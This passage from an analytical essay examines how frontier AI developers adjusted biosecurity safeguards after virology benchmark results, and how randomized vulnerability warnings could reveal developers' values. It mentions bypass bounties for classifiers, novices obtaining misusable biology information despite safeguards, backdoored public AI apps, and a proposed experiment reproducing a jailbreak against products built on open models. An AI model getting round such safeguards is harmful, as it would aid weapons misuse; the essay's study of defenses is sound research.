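A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes classifiers that block a narrow class of content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, rewards for people who find ways round the classifiers, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these protections. Its policy calls for them whenever it can't show that a model is well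 below the danger threshold, and it chose not to wait for a firm answer. It said it might remove them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

Anthropic had started the work before the TIME article. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided to prepare the protections while its most recent model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need them. So in April Anthropic was building a safeguard it had not yet launched, and the snapshot would have recorded that as inaction.

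The VCT may not have caused the change, since Amodei's essay credits the company's own tests. Capability also seems to have mattered. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 but kept Sonnet 4, the weaker model, under the older ASL-2 protections. The company's values and the public evidence were the same for both models, so the difference in protections most likely came from what each model could do, or what Anthropic believed it could do.

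### Four developers by August 2025

OpenAI also acted before it thought its models had become dangerous. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025) predicted that coming models would reach "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI wrote that it would not be acceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. Its o3 model already had early versions of these safeguards, although OpenAI considered it still below the High level.

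By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their strongest models might have dangerous capabilities in biology, and that they had added safeguards. Until three months earlier, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, companies had said that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. OpenAI changed its position in July with ChatGPT Agent, and Google DeepMind did so in August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. xAI also changed its position in August, for Grok 4, which it had released in July.

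The safeguards appeared to vary in quality. AI Lab Watch, which is critical of all four companies, credits OpenAI and especially Anthropic with decent evidence that their classifiers were hard to bypass. Google DeepMind revealed almost nothing about how well its classifiers worked, and xAI did not explain what its "filters" were. Some of this variation may be in disclosure rather than protection.

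AI Lab Watch also reports that Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before having to meet it, by excluding attacks from many insiders. AI Lab Watch presumes that Anthropic could not meet the old version. If so, the difficulty of complying influenced even a developer that had moved early.

### When xAI received the warning

The start date matters most for xAI. Its *RMF Draft* (2025), dated 10 February, already cites the virologists' 22.1% and 35.4% for the best models as of January, so xAI had the results about ten weeks before TIME published them. An investigator who counted from publication would wrongly conclude that xAI had acted before anyone warned it. The warning xAI received was a little milder than the public one because o3 had not yet come out.

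The draft described what xAI intended to do but set out no safeguards. It listed the VCT as a possible benchmark and gave 15% as an example threshold, though the best models already scored more than twice that. It left the real thresholds to a later version. xAI repeated these figures in a second draft ten days later. Both drafts said the company intended to build adequate safeguards into Grok before general release.

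In July, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report. xAI published one, the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), on 20 August. With safeguards removed, two versions of the model scored 60% and 71% on the VCT's text-only questions. The card also states that xAI had put filters against biological-weapons requests on all its products.

That was about four months after the TIME article and 191 days after the first draft. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told TIME in April that a company without good safeguards in six months' time would be reckless. xAI met that deadline if its filters were good. If the six months had started with the first draft, on 10 February, xAI would have missed the deadline by ten days. The card doesn't say when xAI switched the filters on, so the actual delay may be shorter.

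The EU's legal duties for general-purpose models also began in this period, on 2 August, 18 days before the card, which mentions customers in the EU. xAI (2025) dated a new framework 31 December, the day before California's SB 53 took effect. The framework acknowledges that advanced models without safeguards could make it easier to develop biological weapons. xAI may have believed this since February and written it down when the law required a document.

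### A reassuring trial

The strongest reassuring evidence came from Active Site, a nonprofit that studies how AI affects laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups, who worked without guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that stand in for making a virus. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

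Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can substantially change the result. Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). So the trial is good evidence against a fivefold effect, but is compatible with AI doubling a novice's chances or slightly reducing them. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

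The results appeared on 18 February 2026, by which time the models in the trial were out of date. A co-author, writing for METR, which tests AI models, counts four new frontier models released during the trial. The co-author also notes that 40% of the participants with AI never showed it an image, so they may have got less from the models than a determined attacker would. The trial also didn't test whether AI helps experts. The co-author still advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because building and testing them takes months.

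A later analysis made the result less reassuring. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND went through the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Newer models may not have this problem, whereas better models might not have helped much if the novices had failed only because they lacked practical skill.

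### What forecasters made of the trial

A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute gives a rough idea of how far the trial should have changed a developer's mind. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came out. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI and 12% of those without it to complete the core tasks. The virologists' median predictions, 40% and 30%, were the furthest off.

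The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the spread of estimates narrowed considerably.

By Bayes' rule, a fall of that size corresponds to a finding that is 1.5 times as probable if no such outbreak is coming as if one is. In the earlier example, Developer 1 needed reassuring evidence of 1.6 before it would drop a safeguard, and far more if it had already paid to build one. A developer that took the trial as seriously as the median forecaster did would therefore have had little reason to relax. (The forecasters may have changed their minds more about AI than this suggests, since the estimate also covers outbreaks in which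 AI plays no part.)

The survey doesn't show that the trial caused even this small change. No comparison group answered twice without seeing the results, and three months of other news may have changed the forecasts. The forecasters also saw one another's forecasts, which could have narrowed the spread because people with extreme estimates may move towards everyone else's.

After learning the trial's results, 26 forecasters lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, though none of the 65 had a product to protect.

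The forecasters also stated in advance what would alarm them. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A developer could publish a similar statement, which would make its later reaction much easier to interpret.

### Alarming studies in 2026

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published eight days after the Active Site trial, studied novices working on biology problems at a computer. Those who could use several leading models were 4.16 times more accurate than those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused.

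Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice problems, and only 47 did the programming ones. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

The models in the two February studies were about the same age, so progress in AI doesn't explain the different results. AI helped novices far more with answering biology questions than with doing biology. The studies measure different skills, so they are not the matched pair that the reversal test requires.

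In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult virology task. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make it fail. Plans written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for plans written with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview plans were also significantly better than plans written with only the internet.

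Nobody produced a complete plan, and the plans averaged well over 1.8 errors, the threshold below which Anthropic would have called the result notable. Each group had between six and 12 people. In an earlier trial, plans written with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those written with Opus 4.6, so small differences between models may be due to chance or to changes in the trial conditions. In a separate trial, graders judged that no plan for a catastrophic attack was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low with its safeguards in place.

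### What developers changed afterwards

After the trial, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview improved classifiers and did not release it generally, though Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* cites the risk of cyberattacks as well as biological risks as reasons for the limits on models of that strength. Later in 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The public version, Fable 5, hands a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions to an older model, according to Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Handing off so many questions costs Anthropic more than a narrow classifier would, because paying customers notice it.

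xAI kept its safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) had described filters for biological-weapons requests in November, and seven weeks after the trial xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) again assessed what the model could contribute to such weapons. In September, xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reported tests of Grok 4.6 by an outside company, LatchBio. The model refused 59.2% of dangerous tasks disguised as ordinary research and completed 64.8% of harmless ones, and no other model passed 50% on both.

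The recorded changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind are mostly new programmes rather than new safeguards. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) set out a plan for defending against biological threats, two months after the company introduced a model for biology research. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab in the UK, and that Google DeepMind will work with the lab.

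The table sets the responses against the evidence. "Unknown" means that a fuller search is needed, not that the developer did nothing.

| | By April 2025 | Rest of 2025 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | VCT: best model 43.8%, virologists 22.1% | Developers' own tests of new models | 18 February: Active Site trial, 5.2% against 6.6%. 26 February: computer-based study. April: trial with PhD biologists |
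| **OpenAI** | New safeguards on o3 and o4-mini | June: expects "High" capability. July: says ChatGPT Agent may be dangerous without safeguards | June: biodefence plan |
| **Anthropic** | Scores in system cards | May: ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 | April: better classifiers, no general release of Mythos Preview. Later: Fable 5 diverts many biology questions |
| **Google DeepMind** | Declined to comment | August: classifiers for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. September: new version of its framework | Late 2026: work with the UK lab |
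| **xAI** | February: draft framework | July: Grok 4 without a safety report. August: card describes filters | April: new capability assessment. September: outside tests of Grok 4.6 |
| **Meta** | No reaction reported | July: new version of its framework | Unknown |
| **DeepSeek** | No reaction reported | No published framework | Unknown |

Neither Anthropic nor xAI appears to have used the trial as a reason to relax its safeguards. This is weak evidence about either company's values, because by then the models tested in the trial were from the previous year. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May 2026 that the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on the VCT. Amodei's cost figure also suggests that classifiers are fairly cheap for Anthropic to keep.

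### Judging the pairs

Three of the 15 pairs among the six developers are between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which ended 2025 in much the same position. Exposure alone can't explain the differences in timing, since by April all three had models that beat the virologists. A lasting difference in beliefs is also unlikely, because by August all three said that their strongest models might be dangerous. Each changed its position when it released a stronger model, so the release calendar may explain most of the timing. Different action thresholds or a shortage of staff could explain the rest.

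The three companies' similar responses don't prove that they have similar values, and the responses are not independent. AI Lab Watch quotes clauses in which each company reserves the right to do less if its rivals do less. To learn more, an investigator would need to know when each company received the VCT results and when it switched on its classifiers, and to see its internal test results for the models it released before that. Google DeepMind would also have to describe its safeguards in more detail.

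xAI forms a pair with each of these three. Here the record rules out more. xAI had the warning by 10 February, and Grok 4's scores show that the hazard applied to its product. By August it was writing that frontier models significantly lower the barrier to making biological weapons. It can't have thought the hazard negligible by then, although it may have thought so in July.

The main gap in the evidence is what xAI knew when it released Grok 4. It had listed the VCT as a possible benchmark in February. If its staff ran the test before the release, they knew that the model scored far above the virologists. If they didn't, xAI released the model without running a test it already had, perhaps because it was short of time or because the result would not have changed its decision. A third possibility is that the filters were in place from the start and only the paperwork was late. Dated test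 results and the filters' activation log would show which is right. Until someone obtains them, xAI's actions in July could be explained by competitive pressure, a lack of capacity or giving little weight to the harm, and its actions in August by the EU's deadline.

xAI has since written something close to a statement of values. In its September post, it rates the risk of refusing legitimate biological work as "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". Anthropic's choice to divert a broad range of biology questions suggests a different balance. But xAI may simply believe that over-refusal does more damage, for example by slowing the detection of outbreaks, and that would be a difference in information. It also wrote the sentence for publication, in a post that promotes its model. An investigator would need each company's own estimates of the harm from wrongly refusing a scientist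 and from wrongly helping an attacker.

Eight more pairs compare Meta or DeepSeek with one of the four developers above, and for these the record rules out very little. Chow's article doesn't name the developers that received the results privately, so it doesn't establish whether Meta or DeepSeek was among them, though both could have read about the test in April. Both released their main models with open weights in 2025, so the strongest response still available to them was to withhold the next model.

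Lower capability may explain some of DeepSeek's silence. In an evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI estimated that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about eight months. If the same lag applied to virology, Chinese models would have passed the median virologist around October 2024 and matched Claude Opus 4 around January 2026. Lower capability could then explain a delay of several months, but not a permanent lack of safeguards. CAISI's figure compares countries rather than companies, so Meta needs a separate test. For both companies, the most useful missing records are each model's VCT score at release and proof of who had received the warning.

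The last pair is Meta and DeepSeek. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists a Meta framework dated 14 July 2025 and none for DeepSeek. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) likewise includes Meta but not DeepSeek among 12 companies with published policies. These sources show a difference in documents, and Meta faced a Californian law that rewards companies for having them. Anyone can download the open-weight versions of both companies' models, so outsiders can test for themselves whether the models differ in how much they would help an attacker.

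## Sending warnings at random

In the virology case, the developers that heard about the test results early may have differed from the others in many ways, including how much they cared about the risk. A researcher with hundreds of developers to warn can avoid this problem by choosing at random whom to warn first and what each warning includes.

Suppose a researcher finds the same flaw in 660 products and tosses a coin to decide whether to warn each developer today or in a month. The two groups will have about the same mix of careful and careless developers, and about the same costs, legal duties and exposure. If 35% of the warned developers have fixed the flaw after a month and only 25% of the others have, the warning is the likely reason for the difference, because the coin toss did not depend on the developers' values.

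The result is an average, which suggests that the warning led about ten in every hundred developers to act but doesn't show which ones. The size of the effect also depends on values, since a warning affects only developers that lacked the information and had a low enough action threshold. If the warning makes no difference, the developers may have already known, not read it, not believed it or not cared. Researchers can narrow down the reason by measuring how many people read the message and by sending different versions of it.

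### Warnings to people who run websites

Most experiments of this kind concern ordinary software, so they are evidence about how people respond to security warnings rather than about AI developers. In April 2014 the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read servers' memory. Three weeks later, more than 200,000 servers were still vulnerable, not counting devices that their owners probably couldn't patch. For *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues randomly divided the network contacts responsible for most of these servers into two halves. They emailed each contact a list of its vulnerable machines, the first half on 28 April and the second half on 7 May. After eight days, 39.5% of the first half had patched at least one machine, compared with 26.8% of the second half, which had not yet received the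 email.

The emails told some operators which of their machines were still vulnerable. All 17 operators who answered a survey had already heard of Heartbleed and done something about it. They mostly said that they did not control the machines that were still vulnerable, or that their scans had missed them. An investigator who asked only whether operators knew about Heartbleed would have wrongly ruled out a lack of information.

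More than 77% of the contacts never replied, but 59% of those who didn't reply had patched something within three weeks. A researcher who recorded their silence as a refusal would have been wrong about most of them.

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, varied who received the warning and how much detail it contained. They wrote to thousands of network operators and national security agencies about three problems: industrial control systems open to the internet, gaps in firewalls, and servers that attackers could use to flood a target with traffic. Detailed messages sent directly to the operators worked best. After two weeks, they had tripled the share of operators who fixed an exposed control system and more than doubled the share who fixed a firewall gap. But at most 18% fixed anything, and no version of the message had a clear effect on the servers, a problem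 operators had heard about many times before.

This experiment also varied only the information operators were given, and much of it never reached them. When the researchers asked the US government's response team to pass on the warnings, operators did no better than those who got no warning, probably because the team did not forward the emails. Of the operators whose email linked to a page of details, about 17% visited the page, and no more than 40% of those visitors fixed the problem.

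Recipients read an even smaller share of warnings in a study of more than 44,000 vulnerable websites. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016), in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, randomly split the sites into five equal groups, warned four through different channels and left the fifth alone. Recipients read only 2,064 of the 35,832 reports sent (5.8%), and about 40% of those readers then fixed the flaw. If the warnings led only those readers to act, the campaign raised the share of fixed sites by at most 2.3 percentage points (40% of 5.8%).

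In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, the same team (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2018) studied at which step warnings failed by testing six styles of email on more than 24,000 sites. Some had left their source code repository open to the public, and others ran an outdated version of WordPress, a program for building websites. One style of email contained an image that loaded when someone opened the message, so the researchers could follow each step.

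| | Exposed code repository | Outdated WordPress |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that got the email with the image | 1,548 | 2,370 |
| Opened the email (at least) | 32% | 27% |
| Viewed the full report, among those who opened the email | 26% | 15% |
| Fixed the flaw, among those who opened the email and viewed the report | 74% | 33% |
| Fixed the flaw, among all sites that got this email | 24.2% | 15.8% |
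| Fixed the flaw, among sites that got no email | 13.0% | 14.2% |

The 74% is misleading because operators chose whether to read the report, and those who read technical reports are probably more diligent anyway. The last two rows give a fair comparison because the email was sent at random. For exposed repositories, the email raised the share of fixed sites by 11.2 points. If an unopened email has no effect, the whole rise came from the 32% who opened it, so the effect on them was about 35 points (11.2 divided by 0.32). It could be smaller, since some people may have read the email without loading the image.

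The same calculation for WordPress gives an effect of only 6 points, and the difference behind it could easily be due to chance. So unread email explains much of the weak response for repositories but not for WordPress, where even the people who opened the message mostly did nothing. Neglect may be part of the reason. Among operators who viewed the WordPress report, those who fixed the flaw had last updated their site an average of 60 days earlier, compared with 115 days for those who didn't. When the researchers contacted operators who had viewed the report and done nothing, 15 replied. Six of them thought a fix was unnecessary, in some cases because they planned to stop using WordPress.

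### Adding a legal threat

None of those emails threatened anyone. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a legal argument works better than a plain warning. The researchers found German websites that used Google Analytics, which measures a site's visitors, but had not turned on a setting that shortens the visitors' internet addresses. A German court had ruled that leaving the setting off breaks privacy law. The setting is easy to change, and the researchers excluded public bodies, which are exempt from the fines, so the effort required and the legal risk varied little between the sites.

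The sample was 4,594 owners of 4,754 sites. A control group received no message, and every other owner received a letter or an email from a private citizen, a group of computer scientists or a group of legal researchers. The message described the problem in one of three ways. After about a month, 7% of the control group had fixed the problem, compared with 30% of owners who read that it harmed their visitors' privacy, 43% of those who read that it broke the law, and 50% of those who also read about the fines.

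The privacy message gave owners information that few of them had, since only 13% of those surveyed had known that the setting was off. The two legal messages gave owners both information and an incentive, because an owner may not have known about the legal duty either. But the content they added to the privacy message was about consequences for the owner, not harm to visitors, so the extra 13 and 20 points are evidence that self-interest matters.

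The sender mattered too. Using the same set of messages, legal researchers got 45% of owners to act and computer scientists got 39%. Maass and colleagues suggest that owners considered whether the sender could make trouble for them. This fits with the finding that owners trusted the private citizen least but acted on the citizen's messages about as often as on the computer scientists'.

The owners who ignored the privacy message may still have cared about their visitors. The researchers themselves say the setting does little for privacy in practice, so these owners may have correctly judged the harm to be small. Likewise, AI developers who care about safety might ignore a warning about a jailbreak they think is harmless.

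An internet provider can apply much stronger pressure by cutting a customer off until the problem is gone. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied this kind of quarantine in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, and Maass and colleagues report that it worked better than email. Quarantine changes both information and incentives, because a customer who loses the connection also learns that something is wrong.

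### Prompts, pay and a code of ethics

Two experiments tested programmers instead of operators. In earlier laboratory studies, students wrote code to store users' passwords, and none stored them securely unless the researchers asked them to. The students often said they would have taken more care for a real company. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this claim in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* by hiring 43 freelancers online for a similar task. They varied the pay and whether the instructions asked for security. According to The Register (2019), the freelancers did not know they were in a study.

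The results gave the excuse little support. Sophos News (2019) reports that only 15 of the 43 used salting, a standard step that makes stolen passwords harder to crack, and that the researchers advise against expecting developers to store passwords securely unless explicitly asked. A request gives a freelancer information about what the client wants, but it also changes incentives, since a client who asks for security may check for it. Pay is purely an incentive, though a weak one here because a freelancer can accept a higher fee and still store passwords badly. With only about 20 people on each side of a comparison, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

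McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tried something closer to changing values. They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios and told some of them to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. The code made no detectable difference to their answers. It gave them no information about the hazards in the scenarios and no reward or penalty. It reminded them of a norm that most of them may have already accepted.

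Participants who had heard of a news story about a similar case were less likely to say they would do the unethical thing, according to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that reviews software research. That group was very small, and the study had not randomly assigned people to hear the news. The difference may exist because people who care about ethics follow such stories more closely.

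### Warnings about AI products

Researchers have begun to send warnings to AI developers in bulk. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) examined 972,546 public AI apps on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, which are sites for sharing models and the apps built on them. The researchers sent 643 emails about flaws and separately reported 27 apps that contained backdoors, which led to eight removals. They did not send the warnings at random, and they had no comparison group of similar apps whose owners heard nothing, so it is unclear how many of the eight would have disappeared anyway.

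*RiskRAG* (2025) describes a tool that drafts a report on a model's risks. In user studies, the tool helped developers, designers and media professionals identify risks and think of ways to reduce them, but the studies did not measure whether they changed a product as a result. About 86% of the 450,000 model descriptions on Hugging Face in July 2024 did not mention any risks, which suggests that people who build on open models have plenty to learn about risks.

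### A test for people who build on open models

Thousands of people fine-tune open models (train them further on their own data) or deploy them in products, which is enough for a proper experiment. Many may not follow security news, if they resemble the programmers in the survey by Kula and colleagues who had never heard about their vulnerable libraries. Suppose a researcher discovers a jailbreak that works on products built on one popular open model. The researcher sends every developer the same plain warning, which names the product and describes the flaw. Three coin tosses then decide whether that developer's warning also includes each of these:

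- a reproduction, meaning the exact steps and a script that shows the attack working on the developer's own product
- a ready fix, such as a tested filter that the developer can install in a few minutes
- a legal notice, meaning an accurate statement of a law that applies to the product and the penalty for breaking it

This is a factorial design, in which researchers vary several things independently at the same time. Three yes-or-no choices make eight versions of the warning. Another group, also chosen at random, gets the plain warning a few weeks later. After a month, the researcher tries the attack on every product and counts how many developers have fixed the flaw.

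| Comparison | What changes | What more fixes would show |
|---|---|---|
| Plain warning or no warning yet | The developer learns of the flaw, so p rises | Some developers lacked the information and cared enough to act on it |
| With or without a reproduction | p rises further for developers that doubted the warning | Disbelief held some back, though a reproduction also saves staff time |
| With or without a ready fix | C falls | Cost or a lack of staff held some back, whatever their beliefs and values |
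| With or without a legal notice | The expected penalty, F, rises | Some could have acted, but harm to others was not enough to make them |

Suppose the sample contains equal numbers of developers like Developers 1, 2 and 3 from the earlier example, and the plain warning has a likelihood ratio of 4. The warning makes Developers 1 and 2 act but not Developer 3, so it moves two thirds of the sample. Developer 3 now puts the probability of harm at 80%, and a legal notice that adds an expected penalty of 1.2 makes it act too, since 0.8 × (2 + 1.2) = 2.56. Like liability in general, a legal notice mainly moves developers that think the harm is likely but give it little weight.

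That holds only if the law penalises harm rather than inaction. Legal notices can also make recipients overreact. In the German experiment, 36% of the website owners who complied removed Google Analytics altogether, and Maass and colleagues note that the financial risks of ignoring copyright notices have led recipients to remove lawful material. The researcher should therefore count withdrawn products separately from fixed ones.

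No version of the warning changes how much a developer cares, so the test reveals values only through behavior that differences in information don't explain. If a developer received the reproduction and the fix and still did nothing, low concern becomes more likely, but an abandoned product or an unread email would also produce no response. Each warning should therefore link to a page that records visits.

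The researcher should also collect contact details before tossing the coins, because the owners who answer requests for them are probably the more attentive ones. *Your Space is My Zone*, for example, made such requests in an app's discussion forum when it had no email address for the owner. Collecting the details may take some work, since Piao and colleagues found many vendors without a reporting channel.

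### How many developers it takes

The usual formula for the number of developers in each of two groups is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that respond in each group. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 25% to 35%, this is 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.2275) / 0.01, or about 326, and a slightly more exact version gives 329. So the test needs about 330 developers per group. A rise from 25% to 30% would need about 1,250 per group.

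The test needs many more developers when some of them don't read the warning. If only a third read it and it raises their response by 10 points, the average rise across the whole group is 3.3 points, and the test needs about 2,800 developers per group. Spending money on finding the right addresses may therefore help more than adding developers to the mailing list.

The factorial design needs fewer developers than separate groups would. With 660 developers spread over the eight versions, about 330 have the reproduction and 330 don't, and the same is true of the fix and the legal notice, so the same 660 serve for all three comparisons. The comparison with no warning needs 330 developers who wait and 330 who get only the plain warning. Only about 80 of the 660 get the plain warning alone, so adding the missing developers brings the total to about 1,240, compared with 1,650 for five separate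 groups of 330. This advantage disappears if the researcher wants to know whether the effect of one addition depends on another, for example whether a legal notice works only when a fix comes with it. Detecting a 10-point difference of that kind takes about four times as many developers as detecting a 10-point effect of one addition.

There are far too few frontier developers for an experiment that sends warnings at random. Suppose a researcher warns five of ten at random, and four of the five respond, compared with one of the other five. If the warning made no difference, the same five developers would have responded regardless of who was warned. The researcher could have chosen the five to warn in 252 ways, and 52 of those would have produced a split at least as uneven as four to one, in either direction. The two-sided exact p-value for this large difference is therefore 52/252, or about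 0.21, well above the usual limit of 0.05.

If all five warned developers responded and only one of the five unwarned developers did, the difference would barely be statistically significant (p = 0.048). But even if the warning raised each developer's chance of responding from 20% to 80%, a very large effect, the test would detect it only about 38% of the time. A researcher could repeat the experiment with warnings about many different flaws, but would still be studying the same ten companies, which would soon learn to expect the warnings.

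### Delaying a warning on purpose

When researchers delay warning a control group of developers, those developers' users stay at risk in the meantime. In the Heartbleed experiment, roughly 300 more contacts would have started patching by 7 May if the second half had reacted as quickly as the first. Attackers had been trying to exploit the flaw since the day after its disclosure. The delay is easier to defend because the flaw had been public for three weeks and the second half waited only nine days longer than the first.

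Staggered delivery of this kind is usually the best way to have a control group, since everyone gets the warning and chance decides only the order. Sometimes it adds no delay. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) points out that not everyone who finds flaws has the capacity to report them at scale. If a small team can send and follow up only 100 warnings a week, most developers have to wait anyway, and a lottery is a fair way to choose who goes first. But the comparison ends when the second group gets its warning. Both halves in the Heartbleed experiment reached a patching rate of about 57% within a couple of weeks, so the experiment shows that the email sped up patching but not whether it made a lasting difference.

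For a severe hazard, even a short delay is hard to justify. A researcher who finds a way to get weapons instructions out of many products should warn every developer at once and include the fix if there is one. Varying the legal notice may still be acceptable. Li and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem with the firewall gaps, because another team was about to publish them. They warned everyone, randomised only the channel and the wording, and used the 25 days before the warnings as a rough substitute for a control group.

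Recipients may also behave differently if they know they are part of a study. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), another German experiment that did not hide its purpose, acknowledges this limitation. Maass and colleagues hid their study until the end, then told everyone, with approval from two universities' ethics committees and a dean at the third. Of the 764 recipients who contacted them, 260 sent thanks and 19 complained, some threatening legal action. A deceptive legal notice would be much harder to defend than a concealed study, so any law cited in a warning must really apply.

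### When warned developers tell others

Developers who receive a warning may pass it on, which helps users but makes the experiment less accurate. Suppose a warning raises the response rate from 25% to 35%. If a fifth of the control group hears about it, that group's response rate rises to 27%. The measured effect then falls from 10 points to 8, so the researcher would underestimate how much information matters and would need about 520 developers per group instead of about 330.

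The German experiment had two such leaks. Recipients shared its free checking tool on social media, and someone used it to check 3.1% of the control group's sites. One owner also contacted WordPress.com, which then corrected the setting for every site on its free service, so the researchers had to drop 22 sites. The same could happen with AI products if one warned developer alerts Hugging Face or the maker of the base model, because a single change there could protect the whole control group at once.

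One remedy is to randomly assign whole clusters of developers who are likely to talk to each other, such as everyone in one online community. Maass and colleagues did this on a small scale by keeping all of an owner's sites in the same group. Assigning clusters requires a larger sample because developers in a cluster tend to behave alike. With ten developers per cluster and a modest correlation of 0.05 in their behavior, each group needs about 480 developers instead of 330.

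The researcher can also measure how often warnings reach developers who weren't sent one, by warning half the developers in some communities and none in others. If unwarned developers fix the flaw more often in the communities where others were warned, the difference shows how widely the news spread and how many developers acted on it without being warned directly.

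## Reading the pattern of mistakes across many decisions

Only about ten companies build frontier models, which is too few for an experiment that assigns warnings at random. But each company has to decide how to respond to many reports. With enough of these decisions, an investigator can estimate how well a developer tells serious reports from harmless ones, which depends mostly on information, and how readily it acts when it is unsure, which depends partly on values.

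### Three developers with 1,000 reports each

Suppose three new developers, A, B and C, each receive 1,000 reports, of which 100 later prove serious and 900 harmless. A developer's true-positive rate is the share of serious reports it acts on, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless reports it acts on.

| Developer | Serious reports acted on | Harmless reports acted on | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Separation | Apparent threshold |
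|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 180 | 90% | 20% | 2.1 | 6.5% |
| B | 60 | 36 | 60% | 4% | 2.0 | 33% |
| C | 60 | 180 | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 13% |

A developer can always catch more serious reports by acting more readily, but it will also act on more harmless ones. If we plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every level of readiness, we get the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A developer that becomes more cautious moves along its curve, and to reach a higher curve it has to get better at telling serious reports from harmless ones.

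To estimate the curve from a single point, assume that each developer in effect gives every report a score and acts on those above a cutoff. The scores of harmless reports form a bell curve, and the scores of serious reports form another of the same width further to the right. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is

separation = z(true-positive rate) − z(false-positive rate)

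where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For A this is 1.28 − (−0.84), or about 2.1. A and B therefore lie on nearly the same curve, and the small gap between them could easily be chance. C is on a much lower one.

The last column gives the probability that a report is serious when its score is exactly at the cutoff. A score at A's cutoff is 0.63 times as likely for a serious report as for a harmless one. The odds that a report is serious are 1 to 9 before it is read, so Bayes' rule gives a probability of 6.5%. The probability at B's cutoff is 33%.

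Counting actions alone is a misleading way to judge how conscientious a developer is. A acts on 270 reports, C on 240 and B on 96, which makes A and C look similarly conscientious and B look careless. But B and C miss the same number of serious reports, and C takes five times as many needless actions as B. If C required the same probability that a report was serious as A does before acting, it would act on about 490 reports and still miss 17 serious ones, compared with A's ten. A developer can therefore act more often than another and still miss more serious reports, even if it cares just as much.

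### Radiologists and pneumonia

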